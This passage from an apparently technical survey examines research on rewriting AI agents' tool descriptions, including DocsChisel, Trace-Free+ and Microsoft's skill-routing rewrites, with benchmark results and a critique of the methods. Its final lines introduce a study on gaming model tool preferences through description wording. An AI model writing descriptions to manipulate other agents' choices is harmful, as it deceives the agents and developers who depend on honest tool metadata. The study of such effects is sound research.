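| DocsChisel | 189 | 4,481 | 12.65 |

DocsChisel takes 12.65 minutes per tool, so processing 74 tools one after another would take almost 16 hours. The token count looks too low to include everything, because it leaves about 900 tokens per round for diagnosing failures, planning, writing and running the agent again. The time is probably the better guide to the resources DocsChisel needs.

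The new descriptions are only 24% longer than the originals. DocsChisel can remove fields as well as add them, and it breaks ties in favour of the shorter text.

### Different failures produce different descriptions

A system that learns from failures can repair only the ones it sees. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) give an example in *EDGEGEN*, using a simulated airline's customer service. Their main contribution is a generator of difficult test cases, such as requests that the airline's policy requires the agent to refuse. To test whether these cases were useful, they had a model improve an agent in two separate runs, with the same starting point and budget. One run used ten scenarios written by people, and the other used ten generated ones.

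| What the scenario tests | Written by people | Generated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing compensation | 0 | 4 |
| Checking a customer's claim against the records | 0 | 3 |
| Looking up airports or one-stop routes | 0 | 3 |
| Enforcing the 24-hour limit on cancellation | 0 | 2 |
| Refusing to cancel part of a booking | 0 | 1 |
| Changing several details of a booking | 5 | 2 |
| Splitting a payment across several methods | 2 | 0 |

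In one generated scenario, a customer wants to cancel and rebook her flight, claiming that it has already departed or been seriously disrupted. The records list the flight as available. The agent passes only if it checks the flight's status and doesn't act on the claim.

The two sets of scenarios led to different edits. After the human-written scenarios, the description of `get_flight_status` specified that the tool returns a status such as "delayed" but no departure or arrival times, and it named the tool to use for times. This edit addresses cases where an agent picks the wrong tool for a legitimate request.

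After the generated scenarios, the new text for `book_reservation` helped with parameter filling by giving the exact format of its parameters, including a warning that the date of birth goes in `dob` and not `date_of_birth`. The new text for `cancel_reservation` addressed whether to make the call, with a list of the four conditions under which a customer may cancel and an instruction to refuse if none applied.

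The contrast is less sharp in the agent as a whole, because the human-written scenarios also produced a list of cancellation rules, which the model put in the system prompt. So the failures affected where the model put a rule as well as whether it wrote one. A rule in the tool's description has a practical advantage, because agents with a different system prompt also get it when they use the tool.

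Abichandani and colleagues tested the agents on ten other human-written scenarios. An agent's score was the average share of each task's requirements that it met. With Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, the score rose from 0.43 to 0.51 after the human-written scenarios and to 0.56 after the generated ones. With GPT-5.4, it rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after the human-written scenarios and to 0.80 after the generated ones. Ten test scenarios are too few to settle which set is better, and the system prompts changed along with the tool descriptions, so the scores don't show how much the descriptions alone contributed.

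The study also shows that some recorded failures aren't the agent's fault. The researchers examined 15 failed airline runs on generated tasks and traced ten to the agent, four to invalid tasks and one to invalid data. They also checked ten recorded successes, and only six were correct. A rewriting system that accepted all these labels would try to fix a description when the test was at fault, and might add a sentence that misleads the agent on real requests. Someone should therefore read a sample of the failures before a model rewrites anything.

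Anthropic describes a less automated version of the same process in its 2025 advice on writing tools. Its engineers run an agent on a set of test tasks, paste the transcripts into Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and have Claude revise many tools at once. They keep a separate set of tasks for the final test, to check that the revisions don't merely fit the first set. On these separate tasks, the revised tools outperformed even those that the company's researchers had written by hand. Claude revised the tools' code as well as their descriptions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new descriptions.

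Test tasks also need to be hard enough to expose bad descriptions. One of Anthropic's examples of a weak task is to search the payment logs for `purchase_complete` and `customer_id=9182`. The request contains the values that the agent has to pass, so the agent will probably succeed even if the parameter descriptions are bad, and the transcript will contain nothing to repair. In the stronger version, customer 9182 reports three charges for one purchase, and the agent has to find the relevant log entries and any other customers with the same problem. The agent must work out the search terms itself, so a vague description can cause a visible failure.

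Anthropic also recommends looking for patterns in the calls. If many calls fail because of invalid parameters, a description may need clearer wording or better examples. Many redundant calls may instead be due to a limit on the size of results, which should be fixed in the tool's settings.

Claude's addition of "2025" to web searches fits neither pattern, because those searches caused no errors. Anthropic found the problem by examining Claude's inputs to the tool. DocsChisel might have missed it, because its diagnosis step uses only traces of failed tasks. If a biased search still led to an acceptable answer, the trace would have counted as a success. To catch such mistakes, developers also need to read some successful traces.

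## Trace-Free+, a small model that rewrites descriptions from the schema

Systems like DocsChisel learn from execution traces, but a newly published tool has none. Collecting traces may be unsafe, and they can contain private data, such as salaries in a payroll system.

Guo and colleagues at Intuit, a financial software company, built Trace-Free+ for these situations. This four-billion-parameter language model takes a tool's name, input schema and current description, and writes a new description. It does not change the schema, because the researchers considered it infeasible to repair parameters without calling the tool.

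Trace-Free+ learned from the failures of other tools. The method relies on tools failing in similar ways. If several servers require an IP address and reject a domain name, the model can add a warning about this to the description of a similar tool that no agent has tried.

### Training examples from 991 tools

The training tools came from ToolBench, a collection of web APIs from the marketplace RapidAPI. Many of these APIs no longer work, so Guo and colleagues first had an agent call them and label each one as good, bad or unknown. Of 9,640 providers, only 1,234 had only working APIs. The researchers then removed providers that appear in their test benchmarks and those with fewer than three APIs, which left 107. The final training set had 991 tools.

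A language model wrote 2,189 requests for these tools. For each request, it picked three APIs that depend on one another, such as one that finds an ID another needs. It then described a task that required all three, without naming them. An agent attempted the requests, and the researchers saved its successes and failures.

They worked with three versions of each description:

- **D0** is the original text.
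- **D1** is a rewrite that follows general guidelines. The researchers began with Anthropic's published advice and adjusted it according to how well agents performed with the results.
- **D2** adds rules drawn from failures to D1. A method called RIMRULE compares each failed run with the correct sequence of calls and turns the cause into a general rule. One such rule is that a parameter called `ip_address` accepts only IPv4 and IPv6 addresses.

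Trace-Free+ learned to produce D2. Its training examples came in two forms with the same target:

```text
With traces:     name + schema + D0 + summary of traces  ->  D2
Without traces:  name + schema + D0                      ->  D2
```

Guo and colleagues used a curriculum that raised the share of training examples without traces from 10% in the first stage to 90% in the second. Traces expose the errors that explain why D2 contains its rules, but the model also needs training without them because new tools have no traces.

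This training could teach the model to make good guesses but also to present them as facts. A model might reasonably infer the rule about IP addresses from the parameter's name, but it can't infer from `limit: number` that a particular server allows at most 100 results. If D2 contains that limit, the second form of training still rewards the model for writing it.

Guo and colleagues trained Trace-Free+ from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model, on a single machine with eight GPUs. Intuit has released the model and the dataset. Because the model is small, a company can run it on its own hardware and keep unpublished tool definitions private.

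### The instructions in the prompt

The prompt instructs the model to help an agent decide when to use the API and to help it generate valid parameters. It then lists what the new description should contain. The reasons in the table below draw on the failures covered in earlier sections.

| Instruction | Why it helps |
| --- | --- |
| State when to use the API and when not to | Most original descriptions lack this, and an agent needs it to choose between similar tools |
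| Explain each parameter's meaning, type, constraints and default, and whether it is required | An agent can then see which values it has to get from the user or another tool before it starts the call |
| Work out which parameters depend on or exclude one another | Many schemas can't express these rules |
| Describe likely validation failures and how to avoid them | The agent avoids wasting a step on a rejected call |
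| Don't invent APIs or mention any that weren't provided | A reference to a missing tool could lead the agent to request it |

Trace-Free+ processes one tool at a time and is not allowed to mention other APIs, so its description of a flight tool can include a warning that the tool returns no departure times, but not the name of the tool that does. A person who knows the whole candidate set can add that name afterwards.

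The prompt also tells the model to write general rules rather than copy the whole schema. The reply must be JSON with a single field, `description`, so that a program can insert the text into the tool definition. Intuit's *agent tool optimizer*, the page that accompanies the model, warns that larger changes to the prompt often break the output because the model was trained on this exact wording.

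The instructions tell the model to describe likely validation failures and to infer them from the schema and the old description. Neither source records failures, so for many tools the model can follow both instructions only by guessing.

### Five kinds of information

Guo and colleagues looked for five patterns in the original descriptions of Media and Finance tools. Each pattern appeared in fewer than 12% of those descriptions, though the rates may differ in other categories.

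| Pattern | Example | Descriptions by Trace-Free+ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope of the tool | Returns a player's trophies, not general statistics | 97.2% |
| Parameter constraints | `page` can't be negative | 94.2% |
| Cross-tool dependencies | `player_id` comes from another endpoint | 30.0% |
| Cross-parameter constraints | Pass a period or two dates, never both | 17.1% |
| Output description | Which fields the tool returns | Fewer than with D1 (98.6%) |

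D1 descriptions cover the output more often because the guidelines for them explicitly call for the returned fields. But only 8.5% of them contain a cross-parameter constraint, half the rate of Trace-Free+. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about D2's coverage, so it is unclear how closely the trained model matches its targets.

These figures show how often a description contains a certain kind of statement, whether or not the statement is true. The rate for cross-parameter constraints looks high, since only 9.7% of operations had such a constraint in the catalogue that Martin-Lopez and colleagues summarised. The two studies cover different tools and may count differently, so the gap doesn't prove that Trace-Free+ invented any constraints, but it is a reason to check the ones it writes.

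### Repaired schemas and a corrected path

Guo and colleagues repaired the schemas in the StableToolBench benchmark before testing any descriptions on it. Some schemas omitted a required parameter, listed one that the server didn't support, or gave a parameter the wrong type. An agent called each tool, read the server's errors and corrected the schema.

Every method, including the baseline that keeps the original descriptions, then used the repaired schemas, so the reported gains exclude the effect of the repair. This makes the comparison fairer, but it limits what the results show about new tools, because the repair needed test calls, which may be impossible in a cold start. If a new tool's schema wrongly lists a parameter as optional, Trace-Free+ cannot detect the error and may state it as fact in the new description.

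The main tests work as follows:

1. A model splits the user's request into subtasks that need at most one tool each.
2. GPT-4.1 labels the correct tool for each subtask.
3. The agent, also GPT-4.1, chooses a tool from the candidate set and fills in its parameters.
4. The evaluation records whether the choice was right and the call ran. It then continues with the result of the correct tool, whatever the agent chose.

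The last step is called teacher forcing. Without it, an agent that picked the wrong tool at the start might fail later because it lacked an ID, and the evaluation would attribute the failure to the later tool's description, which didn't cause it.

A query counts as solved only if every subtask succeeds, so teacher forcing doesn't turn a failed query into a success. Giving the agent the list of subtasks probably does make the queries easier, because it doesn't have to plan. The researchers checked 100 of the labels and found 96 correct. At that rate, if errors are independent, about one in nine queries with three subtasks has at least one wrong label.

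A subtask counts as successful if the agent picks the right tool and the call runs, so a call with a plausible but wrong parameter value can pass. The results therefore provide little information about silent failures.

### More gains on multi-step queries

The table shows the share of queries that GPT-4.1 solved with each kind of description. The last two columns come from RestBench, which has 100 queries for 54 film-database tools and 57 queries for 40 Spotify tools. None of the test tools appeared in the training data.

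| Description | StableToolBench, multi-step | StableToolBench, single-step | Film database | Spotify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original (D0) | 33.5% | 59.2% | 49.5% | 34.9% |
| Guidelines only (D1) | 41.5% | 61.6% | 58.0% | 45.7% |
| Model trained without any traces | 44.1% | 59.0% | 57.7% | 44.7% |
| Trace-Free+ | 44.6% | 60.7% | 74.9% | 49.3% |

On multi-step queries, D1 accounts for 8 of the 11 points that Trace-Free+ gains over the original descriptions. A developer could get much of the benefit by giving a language model a good set of guidelines, without training a model.

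On single-step queries, D1 does slightly better than Trace-Free+, and neither improves much on the original descriptions. Guo and colleagues attribute this to their training requests, which need three tools on average, and to the original descriptions, which already left little room for improvement. If they are right about the original descriptions, most of the 41% of single-step queries that still failed did so for reasons that a better description can't fix. They recommend D1 for simple queries and small sets of tools, and Trace-Free+ for multi-step work with many tools.

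Results also varied widely between the three groups of queries in the multi-step average. In the hardest group, which has 61 queries, agents solved 17.6% with the original descriptions, 30.6% with D1, and 41.8% with descriptions from the model trained without traces. In each of the other two groups, results for the three kinds of description were within ten points of each other.

It is harder to tell how much the traces contributed. On StableToolBench's multi-step queries, Trace-Free+ leads the model trained without traces by only half a point. But an appendix on different training mixes lists rates of 47.5%, 48.3% and 46.4% for Trace-Free+ in the three groups. These average 47.4%, not 44.6%, which would make the lead about three points. Guo and colleagues also compared the training mixes on StableToolBench itself, so the result for the best mix may be slightly too high.

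The results on the film database are the strongest evidence that training on traces helps. Trace-Free+ solved 17 more queries out of 100 there than the model trained without traces, and 17 more than D1. On Spotify, it beat D1 by only about two queries. On the Berkeley leaderboard, no model gained more than 2.4 points over the original descriptions.

The average can also rise while many tools get worse. The February 2026 version of the paper gives results by tool for methods that, unlike Trace-Free+, use traces. With D2 descriptions, the share of calls that ran successfully rose by 1.7 points on average, increasing for 14.5% of tools and falling for 14.0%. Some of these changes must be noise. Still, a developer who rewrites a hundred descriptions should compare the results for each tool and be ready to restore some of the originals.

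### Up to 150 additional tools

StableToolBench normally gives the agent about four to seven tools per query. To test larger candidate sets, Guo and colleagues added as many as 150 more tools and put all the definitions in the context at once. They also stopped correcting the agent's path, so the agent had to continue with the result of whatever tool it chose.

On average across the set sizes, the agent solved 60.89% more multi-step queries with Trace-Free+ descriptions than with the originals. Trace-Free+ also reduced the loss in performance from the extra tools by 29.23%, so an agent that lost 10 points with the originals would lose about 7.

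The relative gain in the main test was 33%, so rewriting seems to help more when the agent has more tools. But the two tests also differ in whether they use teacher forcing. Without it, an early mistake affects later steps, which could widen the gap even if the number of tools stayed the same.

Most of the added tools were easy to rule out because about 90% came at random from other categories, and only 10% were relevant to the query. The researchers chose this mix because a harder one would have left little difference between the descriptions. The test shows that clear descriptions help an agent ignore a large number of unrelated tools. But if an agent has 20 similar search tools, descriptions written one tool at a time may not distinguish them.

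### The Walk Score description, line by line

Guo and colleagues published three descriptions that Trace-Free+ wrote for tools it hadn't seen. One tool returns an address's Walk Score, which rates how easy it is to get around on foot. The provider's documentation is public, so readers can check what the model inferred.

The original description begins "Get Walk Score" and gives no range for the coordinates. It describes the `format` parameter as "Type of result to return: (movie, series, episode)", which someone evidently copied from a film database. The table compares the new description with Walk Score's documentation.

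| Part | Trace-Free+ | Provider's documentation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Returns walk, transit and bike scores | The same, in the United States and Canada |
| `lat` and `lon` | From -90 to 90 and from -180 to 180 | No range, but an error code for invalid coordinates |
| `address` | Must not be URL-encoded | "The URL encoded address" |
| `bike` and `transit` | Exactly `1`, not `true` or `on` | Set to `1` to request the score |
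| `format` | `json` or empty, and nothing else | XML or JSON, with XML as the default |
| When not to use it | For live traffic or historical trends | Not covered |

**Purpose.** The new sentence is accurate and more informative than the original, but it leaves out the limit to two countries, which an agent would need to know if a user asked about an apartment in Lyon. Nothing in the schema indicates this limit, so the model could have included it only if it had learned about it in training.

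The coordinate ranges are correct because they follow from how latitude and longitude work. The model can safely supply facts like these for almost any mapping tool.

**Address.** The rule contradicts the documentation, but it may still be right for this tool. A URL can't contain spaces, so software replaces each one with a code such as `%20`, a process called URL encoding. Whether the rule is right depends on which program does the encoding. Walk Score's sample script accepts a plain address and encodes it before calling the API. *Source code for walkscore.api*, the code of a Python client, likewise passes the plain address to its HTTP library.

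If the tool works like these programs, an agent should pass plain text, because an address it had already encoded would be encoded again and `%20` would become `%2520`. If the tool instead inserts the agent's text directly into the URL, the agent has to encode it and the new rule is wrong. The schema lists `address` as a string in both cases, so it doesn't show which applies. Even the example call in the provider's documentation has a faulty code between the house number and the street.

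For bike and transit, the value `1` matches the documentation. The documentation doesn't cover `true` or `on`, so the warning about them is a guess, but it's harmless because `1` works.

The correction to the format field is the most useful. The old description could have led an agent to request a "movie", and the model replaced it with values that make sense for a web API. But the new rule is slightly too strict. The documentation lists XML as a valid format, so the server probably accepts `xml` as an explicit value. An agent can still get XML by leaving the field empty.

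**When not to use it.** Both exclusions are true, but they matter only if an agent might otherwise use a walkability tool for traffic data. That seems less likely than a request for an address outside North America.

The published description omits `wsapikey`, a required parameter for the developer's secret key. As with the order ID in the refund example, the developer's code should add this value, and the schema should leave the parameter out.

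Another Walk Score API has a rule that would be harder to infer. It requires a `city`, plus a `state` for cities in the United States or a `country` for all others. A model given only three text fields might infer this rule, but it might also write that all three are required, or that `state` is optional everywhere.

### Invented constraints

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that Trace-Free+ may sometimes make up constraints for unfamiliar APIs, such as a range of values that the server doesn't enforce. They didn't measure how often this happens, leaving that to future work.

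These rules are hard to judge by reading, as the second published example shows. The tool lists a player's trophies in the racing game Trackmania. The original description gives a default `limit` of 50 results. The new one adds that the limit must be between 1 and 100, and that the server rejects anything higher. Many web APIs have a maximum of 100, so the model may have inferred this correctly or invented it. The third example, for League of Legends, originally had no parameter descriptions, and the model filled in valid divisions, regions and tiers, presumably from its training data.

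An invented constraint can be worse than a missing one because it doesn't cause an error. An agent that exceeds a limit missing from the description gets an error from the server and can try again, but an agent given a false limit obeys it. Suppose the trophy tool actually allows 500 results per call. An agent that needs 500 would make five calls instead of one, and its execution trace would look normal.

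False limits in a tool's description are harder still to notice. If the description wrongly says that the tool doesn't cover historical data, the agent won't call it for a historical question. The agent may tell the user that no tool can answer, and the tool's logs will contain no record of the missed call.

A test call can expose many of these rules. The developer first makes a normal call that works, then repeats it with one value that breaks the rule:

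| Rule in the new description | Test | Result if the rule is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `limit` can't exceed 100 | Request 101 trophies for a player who has more | 101 trophies |
| `format` accepts only `json` or nothing | Pass `xml` | A normal result in XML |
| `address` must not be URL-encoded | Pass the same address in plain and encoded form | The encoded address works and the plain one may fail |

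A third possible outcome of the first test is that the server accepts the call but returns only 100 trophies. The maximum would then be real, but the claim that the server rejects higher values would be false. The description should then warn the agent that some results may be missing.

The initial working call matters because a test can fail for unrelated reasons. If the developer's key has expired, every call fails and every rule appears to be true. The developer also has to read the response body, not just the HTTP status. According to Walk Score, the server returns the success code, 200, even when the key is invalid or the daily quota has run out, and reports the problem only in the body. The body has no separate address field, but it includes a link containing the address, where double encoding would probably be visible.

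These tests take far less work than running an agent on hundreds of tasks. If a tool sends payments and has no test environment, the developer can check the rules against the server's code instead.

If no calls are possible, Intuit suggests a stricter variant of the prompt, which treats the schema as authoritative and forbids requirements that the schema doesn't define. This should make the model less likely to add a maximum of 100 to the trophy tool, but it might also preserve mistakes in the schema. For Walk Score, a model that followed the schema could keep `movie`, `series` and `episode` as the permitted formats.

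## Routing requests in a Microsoft group chat agent

Trace-Free+ writes each description without seeing the agent's other tools, so two similar tools can get descriptions that fit the same requests. Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, tackled this problem in a Microsoft agent for workplace group chats. The agent chooses among nine skills much as other agents choose among tools. The skills find people, look up someone's manager or direct reports, search the web or the company's internal knowledge, schedule meetings, handle email, and write status reports and project plans.

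The planner, a language model, compares each request with the nine descriptions and picks one or more skills. The study measures only this choice, so its results don't cover parameter filling.

### PeopleSearch and GetUserManager

In the paper's example, the skills PeopleSearch and GetUserManager have nearly identical descriptions, and the planner sends a request meant for GetUserManager to PeopleSearch. Zhou and colleagues call this a skill collision. They then show the misrouted request to a model, which writes a more distinctive description for GetUserManager, and the planner chooses correctly. The wording below is invented, but it illustrates the change:

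```text
Before
PeopleSearch:   Finds information about people in the company.
GetUserManager: Gets information about a person in the company.

After
PeopleSearch:   Finds information about people in the company.
GetUserManager: Returns the manager of a named person, for questions
                like "Who does Dana report to?" Does not return job
                titles, contact details or direct reports.
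```

Before the rewrite, both descriptions fit the question about Dana equally well. Afterwards, PeopleSearch still fits loosely, since a manager's name is information about a person, but GetUserManager is the obvious choice.

Microsoft's *Orchestrate copilot topics and actions with generative AI (preview)* gives two such descriptions, one for current weather and one for tomorrow's forecast. Each ends by stating what it doesn't cover. But the description for current weather begins by offering a "weather forecast", which belongs in the other description.

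In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) measured how similarity between skills affects selection accuracy. With 20 clearly different skills, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini always chose correctly. Li then gave each skill a competitor with a similar description but a different function, such as computing an average instead of a sum. One competitor per skill lowered accuracy by 7% to 30%, and two lowered it by 17% to 63%. The longer list wasn't the main cause, because accuracy still fell by 18% to 30% when similar pairs replaced distinct skills and the total stayed at 20. Both models are old, and the stronger one was less affected, so current models probably make fewer of these mistakes.

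Similar tools are common in public collections. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* surveyed 1,470 MCP servers and found 775 tools that shared a name with another tool. Thirty-two servers had a tool called `search`.

### From misrouted requests to a new description

The procedure handles one skill at a time and needs a set of training requests, each labelled with the skills it should go to:

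1. A model receives only the skill's name and writes a first draft of the description.
2. The planner routes the training requests using this draft. The system collects the false positives (requests wrongly sent to the skill), the false negatives (requests wrongly kept from it) and the true positives (requests correctly sent to it).
3. The model receives the current description with up to five false positives, up to five false negatives and a matching number of true positives. It looks for patterns in the errors and rewrites the text.
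4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat up to ten times, or until the skill's F1 on the training requests reaches 90%. The system keeps the version with the highest training F1.

The simpler variant makes one rewrite, from a prompt that contains all the false positives and false negatives.

False positives reduce a skill's precision and false negatives reduce its recall, so both lower its F1. A question about someone's manager that goes to PeopleSearch by mistake is a false negative for GetUserManager and a false positive for PeopleSearch, so it could help in rewriting either skill's description.

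### Results on 372 requests

Product and engineering experts wrote 372 test requests and labelled them with the correct skills. The planner scored an F1 of 79.4% with the hand-tuned descriptions already in use. The table shows the results of replacing a skill's hand-tuned description with an automatically written one. The second column gives the first draft's score on that skill's training requests, and the other columns give the whole agent's score on the test.

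| Skill replaced | First draft, in training | First draft | One rewrite | Repeated rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal knowledge | 58.1% | 77.1% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Project plans | 66.7% | 78.3% | 80.8% | 79.7% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 77.6% | 76.9% | 77.9% |
| Email | 90.3% | 78.6% | 80.4% | 79.8% |
| Web search | 92.6% | 78.4% | 81.0% | 78.1% |
| Direct reports | 95.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% | 78.6% |
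| GetUserManager | 96.2% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| PeopleSearch | 97.0% | 79.2% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Status reports | 100.0% | 77.6% | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Average | – | 78.4% | 79.2% | 79.2% |

Each row replaces one description and keeps the other eight hand-tuned. The averages therefore don't show how an agent with nine automatic descriptions would perform, which could be better or worse. Averaging also makes the differences look small, since one description affects only some of the 372 requests.

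Zhou and colleagues ran the repeated version three times to estimate the noise. The standard deviation of each skill's score averaged 0.78 points, so the 0.2-point gap between hand-tuned and rewritten text is negligible. For the calendar and status report skills, both kinds of rewrite scored 1.5 to 2.5 points lower than the hand-tuned text, so a developer might keep the original wording for those two.

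The production test provides limited evidence about repeated rewriting because the loop rewrote the first draft for only two of the nine skills, internal knowledge and project plans. For the other seven, the first draft already met the 90% threshold on the training requests, so the loop stopped. The "repeated rewriting" results for those seven therefore come from first drafts, and their differences from the first-draft column are presumably noise. The two rewritten skills account for most of the average gain over the first drafts.

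The status report skill also shows a problem with the synthetic training requests. With the first draft of the skill's description, the agent routed all of them correctly, which left no errors to learn from, but the draft scored lower than the hand-tuned text on the test requests. The training requests were evidently easier than the test requests, or lacked whatever made those hard.

In one run, Zhou and colleagues limited each skill to 20 positive and 20 negative training requests, and the rewritten text for GetUserManager scored 66.7%, down from 78.9% for its first draft. They attribute the drop to randomness in the live system, because the skill was stable in the three repeated runs. Whatever the cause, a 12-point drop is a good reason to test a rewrite before releasing it.

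The automated procedure doesn't improve accuracy over hand-tuned text, so its benefit is the time it saves. An applied scientist took 120 minutes to tune one skill's description by hand, while the automated procedure took 3.8 minutes, about 32 times faster. At those rates, nine skills would take 18 hours by hand and 34 minutes automatically. But the comparison covers only one person and one skill, and it's unclear whether the 3.8 minutes include preparing the labelled requests.

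### One rewrite or many

Zhou and colleagues first built a more elaborate system, then used ToolBench, which has roughly 16,000 tools, to decide which parts to keep. The planner had to name the right tool for each request without running any tools. The answer counted as correct was the tool that a language model had called first in an earlier run, and nobody checked each one by hand.

In the main test, a search system shortlisted 20 tools for each request and the planner chose among them. The table shows the gain in F1 over the original descriptions under different designs:

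| Design choice | Options compared | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback | Both kinds of error or only one, with or without correct cases | 4.51 to 4.60 |
| Number of rewrites | One, or up to ten | 4.45 to 4.85 |
| Errors shown per round | Up to five of each kind, or all | 4.51 to 4.85 |
| Competing tool's description | Left alone, or rewritten too | 4.51 to 4.54 |
| Training requests per tool | 5, 10 or 20 of each kind | 4.51 to 4.92 |

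Each choice made a difference of less than half a point. The result for competing tools suggests that developers who control only one of two similar tools need to rewrite only their own description. The result for training requests suggests that ten labelled requests per tool may be enough, though the number of tools in that comparison varied from 31 to 48.

More rounds helped slightly, with gains of 4.24 points for up to 5 rounds, 4.65 for up to 10, and 5.07 for up to 30. A single rewrite that saw every error at once gained 4.45 points, so using up to 30 rounds added about 0.6 points but took many times the computation.

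Repeated rewriting helped DocsChisel much more, but there it had to improve performance on whole tasks, including the values passed to each tool. Choosing a tool is a single decision, and a list of misrouted requests may already contain most of the information needed to write a better description. The choice of rewriting model may also matter, as it did for DocsChisel, but Zhou and colleagues don't name the one they used.

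### A fixed list and a search over 16,000 tools

The same kind of rewrite had different effects depending on how the planner got its candidate set. In the fixed-list test, each request came with 3 to 15 tools. In the search test, the 20 candidates came from the whole collection. These are the results on the set of requests that need several tools from one category:

| | Fixed list | Search |
| --- | --- | --- |
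| F1 with original descriptions | 90.6% | 70.6% |
| Change after a first draft | −1.4 points | About +1.5 to +2.1 points |
| Change after up to ten rewrites | +0.9 points | +4.5 points |
| Tools in the average | 100 | 48 |

With search, a description has to work twice. It first has to place the tool among the top 20 of about 16,000, and only then can the planner choose it. The search system scored every tool against the request by combining a keyword score with a measure of similar meaning, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This weighting worked best:

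`score = 0.2 × keyword score + 0.8 × similarity in meaning`

Many ToolBench descriptions are short notes for developers, such as "Search Book by its name". A first draft adds words that a user's request might contain or resemble, which helps the search system find the tool. A planner with a fixed list is given the tool anyway, so it doesn't need this help. The added words may also do harm, because the model wrote them without information about which requests belong to neighbouring tools. A broad sentence about finding books could lead the planner to choose that tool for requests meant for one that finds authors. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the later gains, which came only after the model was given misrouted requests.

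They conclude that developers should optimise descriptions separately for each setting. Descriptions tuned on fixed lists gained only 0.4 to 1.0 points when moved to the search setting, while those tuned with search gained 3.7 to 4.5.

This comparison exaggerates the difference because the smaller gains are averages over all 100 tools, while the larger ones cover only the 43 to 48 tools that search had wrongly shortlisted for at least one training request. If the other 52 tools neither gained nor lost in the best search setting, the gain of 4.5 points would be about 2.2 points over all 100. Tuning for the right setting would still produce roughly twice the gain, instead of more than four times.

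Agents may also overlook relevant skills in a long fixed list, and rewriting the descriptions may not fix this. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, studied another kind of skill, a file of instructions that an agent opens only if its name and description seem relevant. They kept the relevant skills available in 82 tasks and added irrelevant ones. With 1,000 additions, the share of relevant skills that agents opened fell from 73.6% to 27.4%, and in about half the runs the agents opened no skill. The agents seldom opened a wrong one, so most errors were failures to open a relevant skill, not confusion between similar skills.

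The same models still found 73.9% of the relevant skills when they only had to choose from the full list. On a subset of ten tasks, hiding the descriptions of the irrelevant skills raised the share of relevant skills opened from 18.3% to 63.3%. The relevant descriptions stayed the same, so Liu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the surrounding text.

Their remedy is to have a model shortlist at most five skills before the agent starts. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, this raised the share of tasks solved within three attempts from 38.6% to 51.6%. Guo and colleagues found that better descriptions also reduce the loss from extra tools, but they added at most 150 tools.

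### Which tools gained most

Rewriting helped most with tools that scored poorly with their original descriptions. In the search test, 33 tools had an F1 below 65% on the training requests before rewriting. Rewriting raised their F1 on separate validation requests by 6.27 points on average, compared with 0.63 points for the 15 tools that started higher. Every tool that gained more than ten points was in the lower group.

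A developer with hundreds of tools can therefore route some labelled requests first and rewrite only the descriptions that score badly. The 65% threshold is only a guide, because the original ToolBench descriptions were unusually poor and a carefully written collection may have few tools below it.

### Skills whose scopes overlap

A low first score can also mean that two skills are meant to handle the same requests. Microsoft's internal knowledge skill and PeopleSearch both retrieve some information about people, so a question like "Who worked on the payroll migration?" could reasonably go to either. If the people who label the requests have no consistent rule for such cases, a description can't express one.

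A rewriting model can still improve the training score by describing the particular requests it has seen, but the new text won't help with others. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat much larger gains on training requests than on validation requests as a sign of overlapping scopes. In production, repeated rewriting raised the training F1 of the internal knowledge skill from 58.1% to 88.9%, and that of the project plan skill, which overlaps with status reports, from 66.7% to 94.7%. They report that neither skill's rewritten description then beat the hand-tuned one in the test.

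The results table contradicts that last claim. With rewritten descriptions for these two skills, the agent scored 81.0% and 79.7%, both above the hand-tuned 79.4%, although the second difference is within the noise. An appendix gives another explanation for the gap, which is that the model overfitted because the skills had too few training requests. On ToolBench, only 2 of 48 tools showed such a gap, and tools with low first scores usually made real gains.

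The limit is hard to dispute, but the gap only suggests a problem and doesn't show its cause. Adding labelled requests would help separate overfitting from an overlap in scope, because more data should reduce only the overfitting. A check that takes less work is to have two people label the same requests independently. If they often disagree about which skill is right, the planner has little chance of matching either person.

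Once a team knows that two skills overlap, it can merge them, redraw their scopes or add routing rules. Merging suits skills that do the same job. *ToolScope* (Liu, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) automated this by finding tools with similar definitions, having GPT-4o judge whether they were equivalent, and writing one definition for each group. Merging alone raised correct selection by 22.0, 5.0 and 7.0 points on three benchmarks. Part of the gain came from a change in scoring, because the researchers also updated the reference answers to the merged tools, so an agent was no longer marked wrong for picking the other of two equivalent tools.

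Merging tools with different functions still leaves the model to choose between those functions. Microsoft could combine GetUserManager and the direct reports skill into one lookup with a `relation` parameter, but the model would then have to fill in "manager" or "direct reports" correctly. That might be easier because both options would appear side by side in one schema, but a study of skill selection can't show whether it is.

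Redrawing the scopes keeps both skills and gives each a distinct set of questions. For instance, PeopleSearch could handle all questions about people, and the internal knowledge skill could be limited to documents and policies. The descriptions can then state this boundary, but someone has to make sure that PeopleSearch can answer the questions it takes over.

A routing rule in the agent's instructions specifies which skill to use in particular cases, without changing the skills themselves. Microsoft's guide to building agents in Copilot Studio, *Configure high-quality instructions for generative orchestration*, recommends such rules only where the right tool might be ambiguous. One of its examples sends requests to create a ticket to one topic and other requests for help with a problem to a troubleshooting topic. Such a rule is quick to add but, unlike a skill's description, doesn't carry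 over to other agents that use the same skill.

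## Identical tools with different descriptions

When two skills overlap, as some of Microsoft's do, it can be hard to tell whether an agent chose the wrong one. If two tools do exactly the same thing, either choice serves the user equally well, so any preference must come from something else, such as the wording of their descriptions or their order in the list. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang et al., 2025) used identical tools to measure how far a description alone can shift a model's choice.

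### Two copies in both orders

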